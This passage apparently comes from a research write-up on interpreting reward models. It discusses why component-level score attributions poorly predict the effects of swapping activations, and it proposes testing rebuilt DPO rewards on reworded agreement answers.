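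Even within one reward model, an exact breakdown of the score can be a poor guide to what causes it. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, divided the scores of two explicit reward models among the components of their networks, then swapped each component's activity between the better and the worse answer to see how much the score changed. A component's share of the score did not predict the effect of swapping it (the rank correlation was −0.26 for one model and −0.03 for the other). A component may add little to the score directly but supply information that later components use. SARM's features avoid this problem because they feed directly into the score, but it is still unclear what activates them.

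For a model trained with DPO, researchers could check the rebuilt reward directly, since they can compute the log ratio it is supposed to reproduce. Reworded answers would make a good test, because the rebuilt reward is an explicit reward model, and in the agreement experiment explicit rewards extended a preference for "yes" to "certainly" while implicit ones did not. The rebuilt reward might therefore contain a clean feature for agreement even though the DPO reward ranks "certainly" below "nope", which would make the DPO reward look more meaningful than it is.
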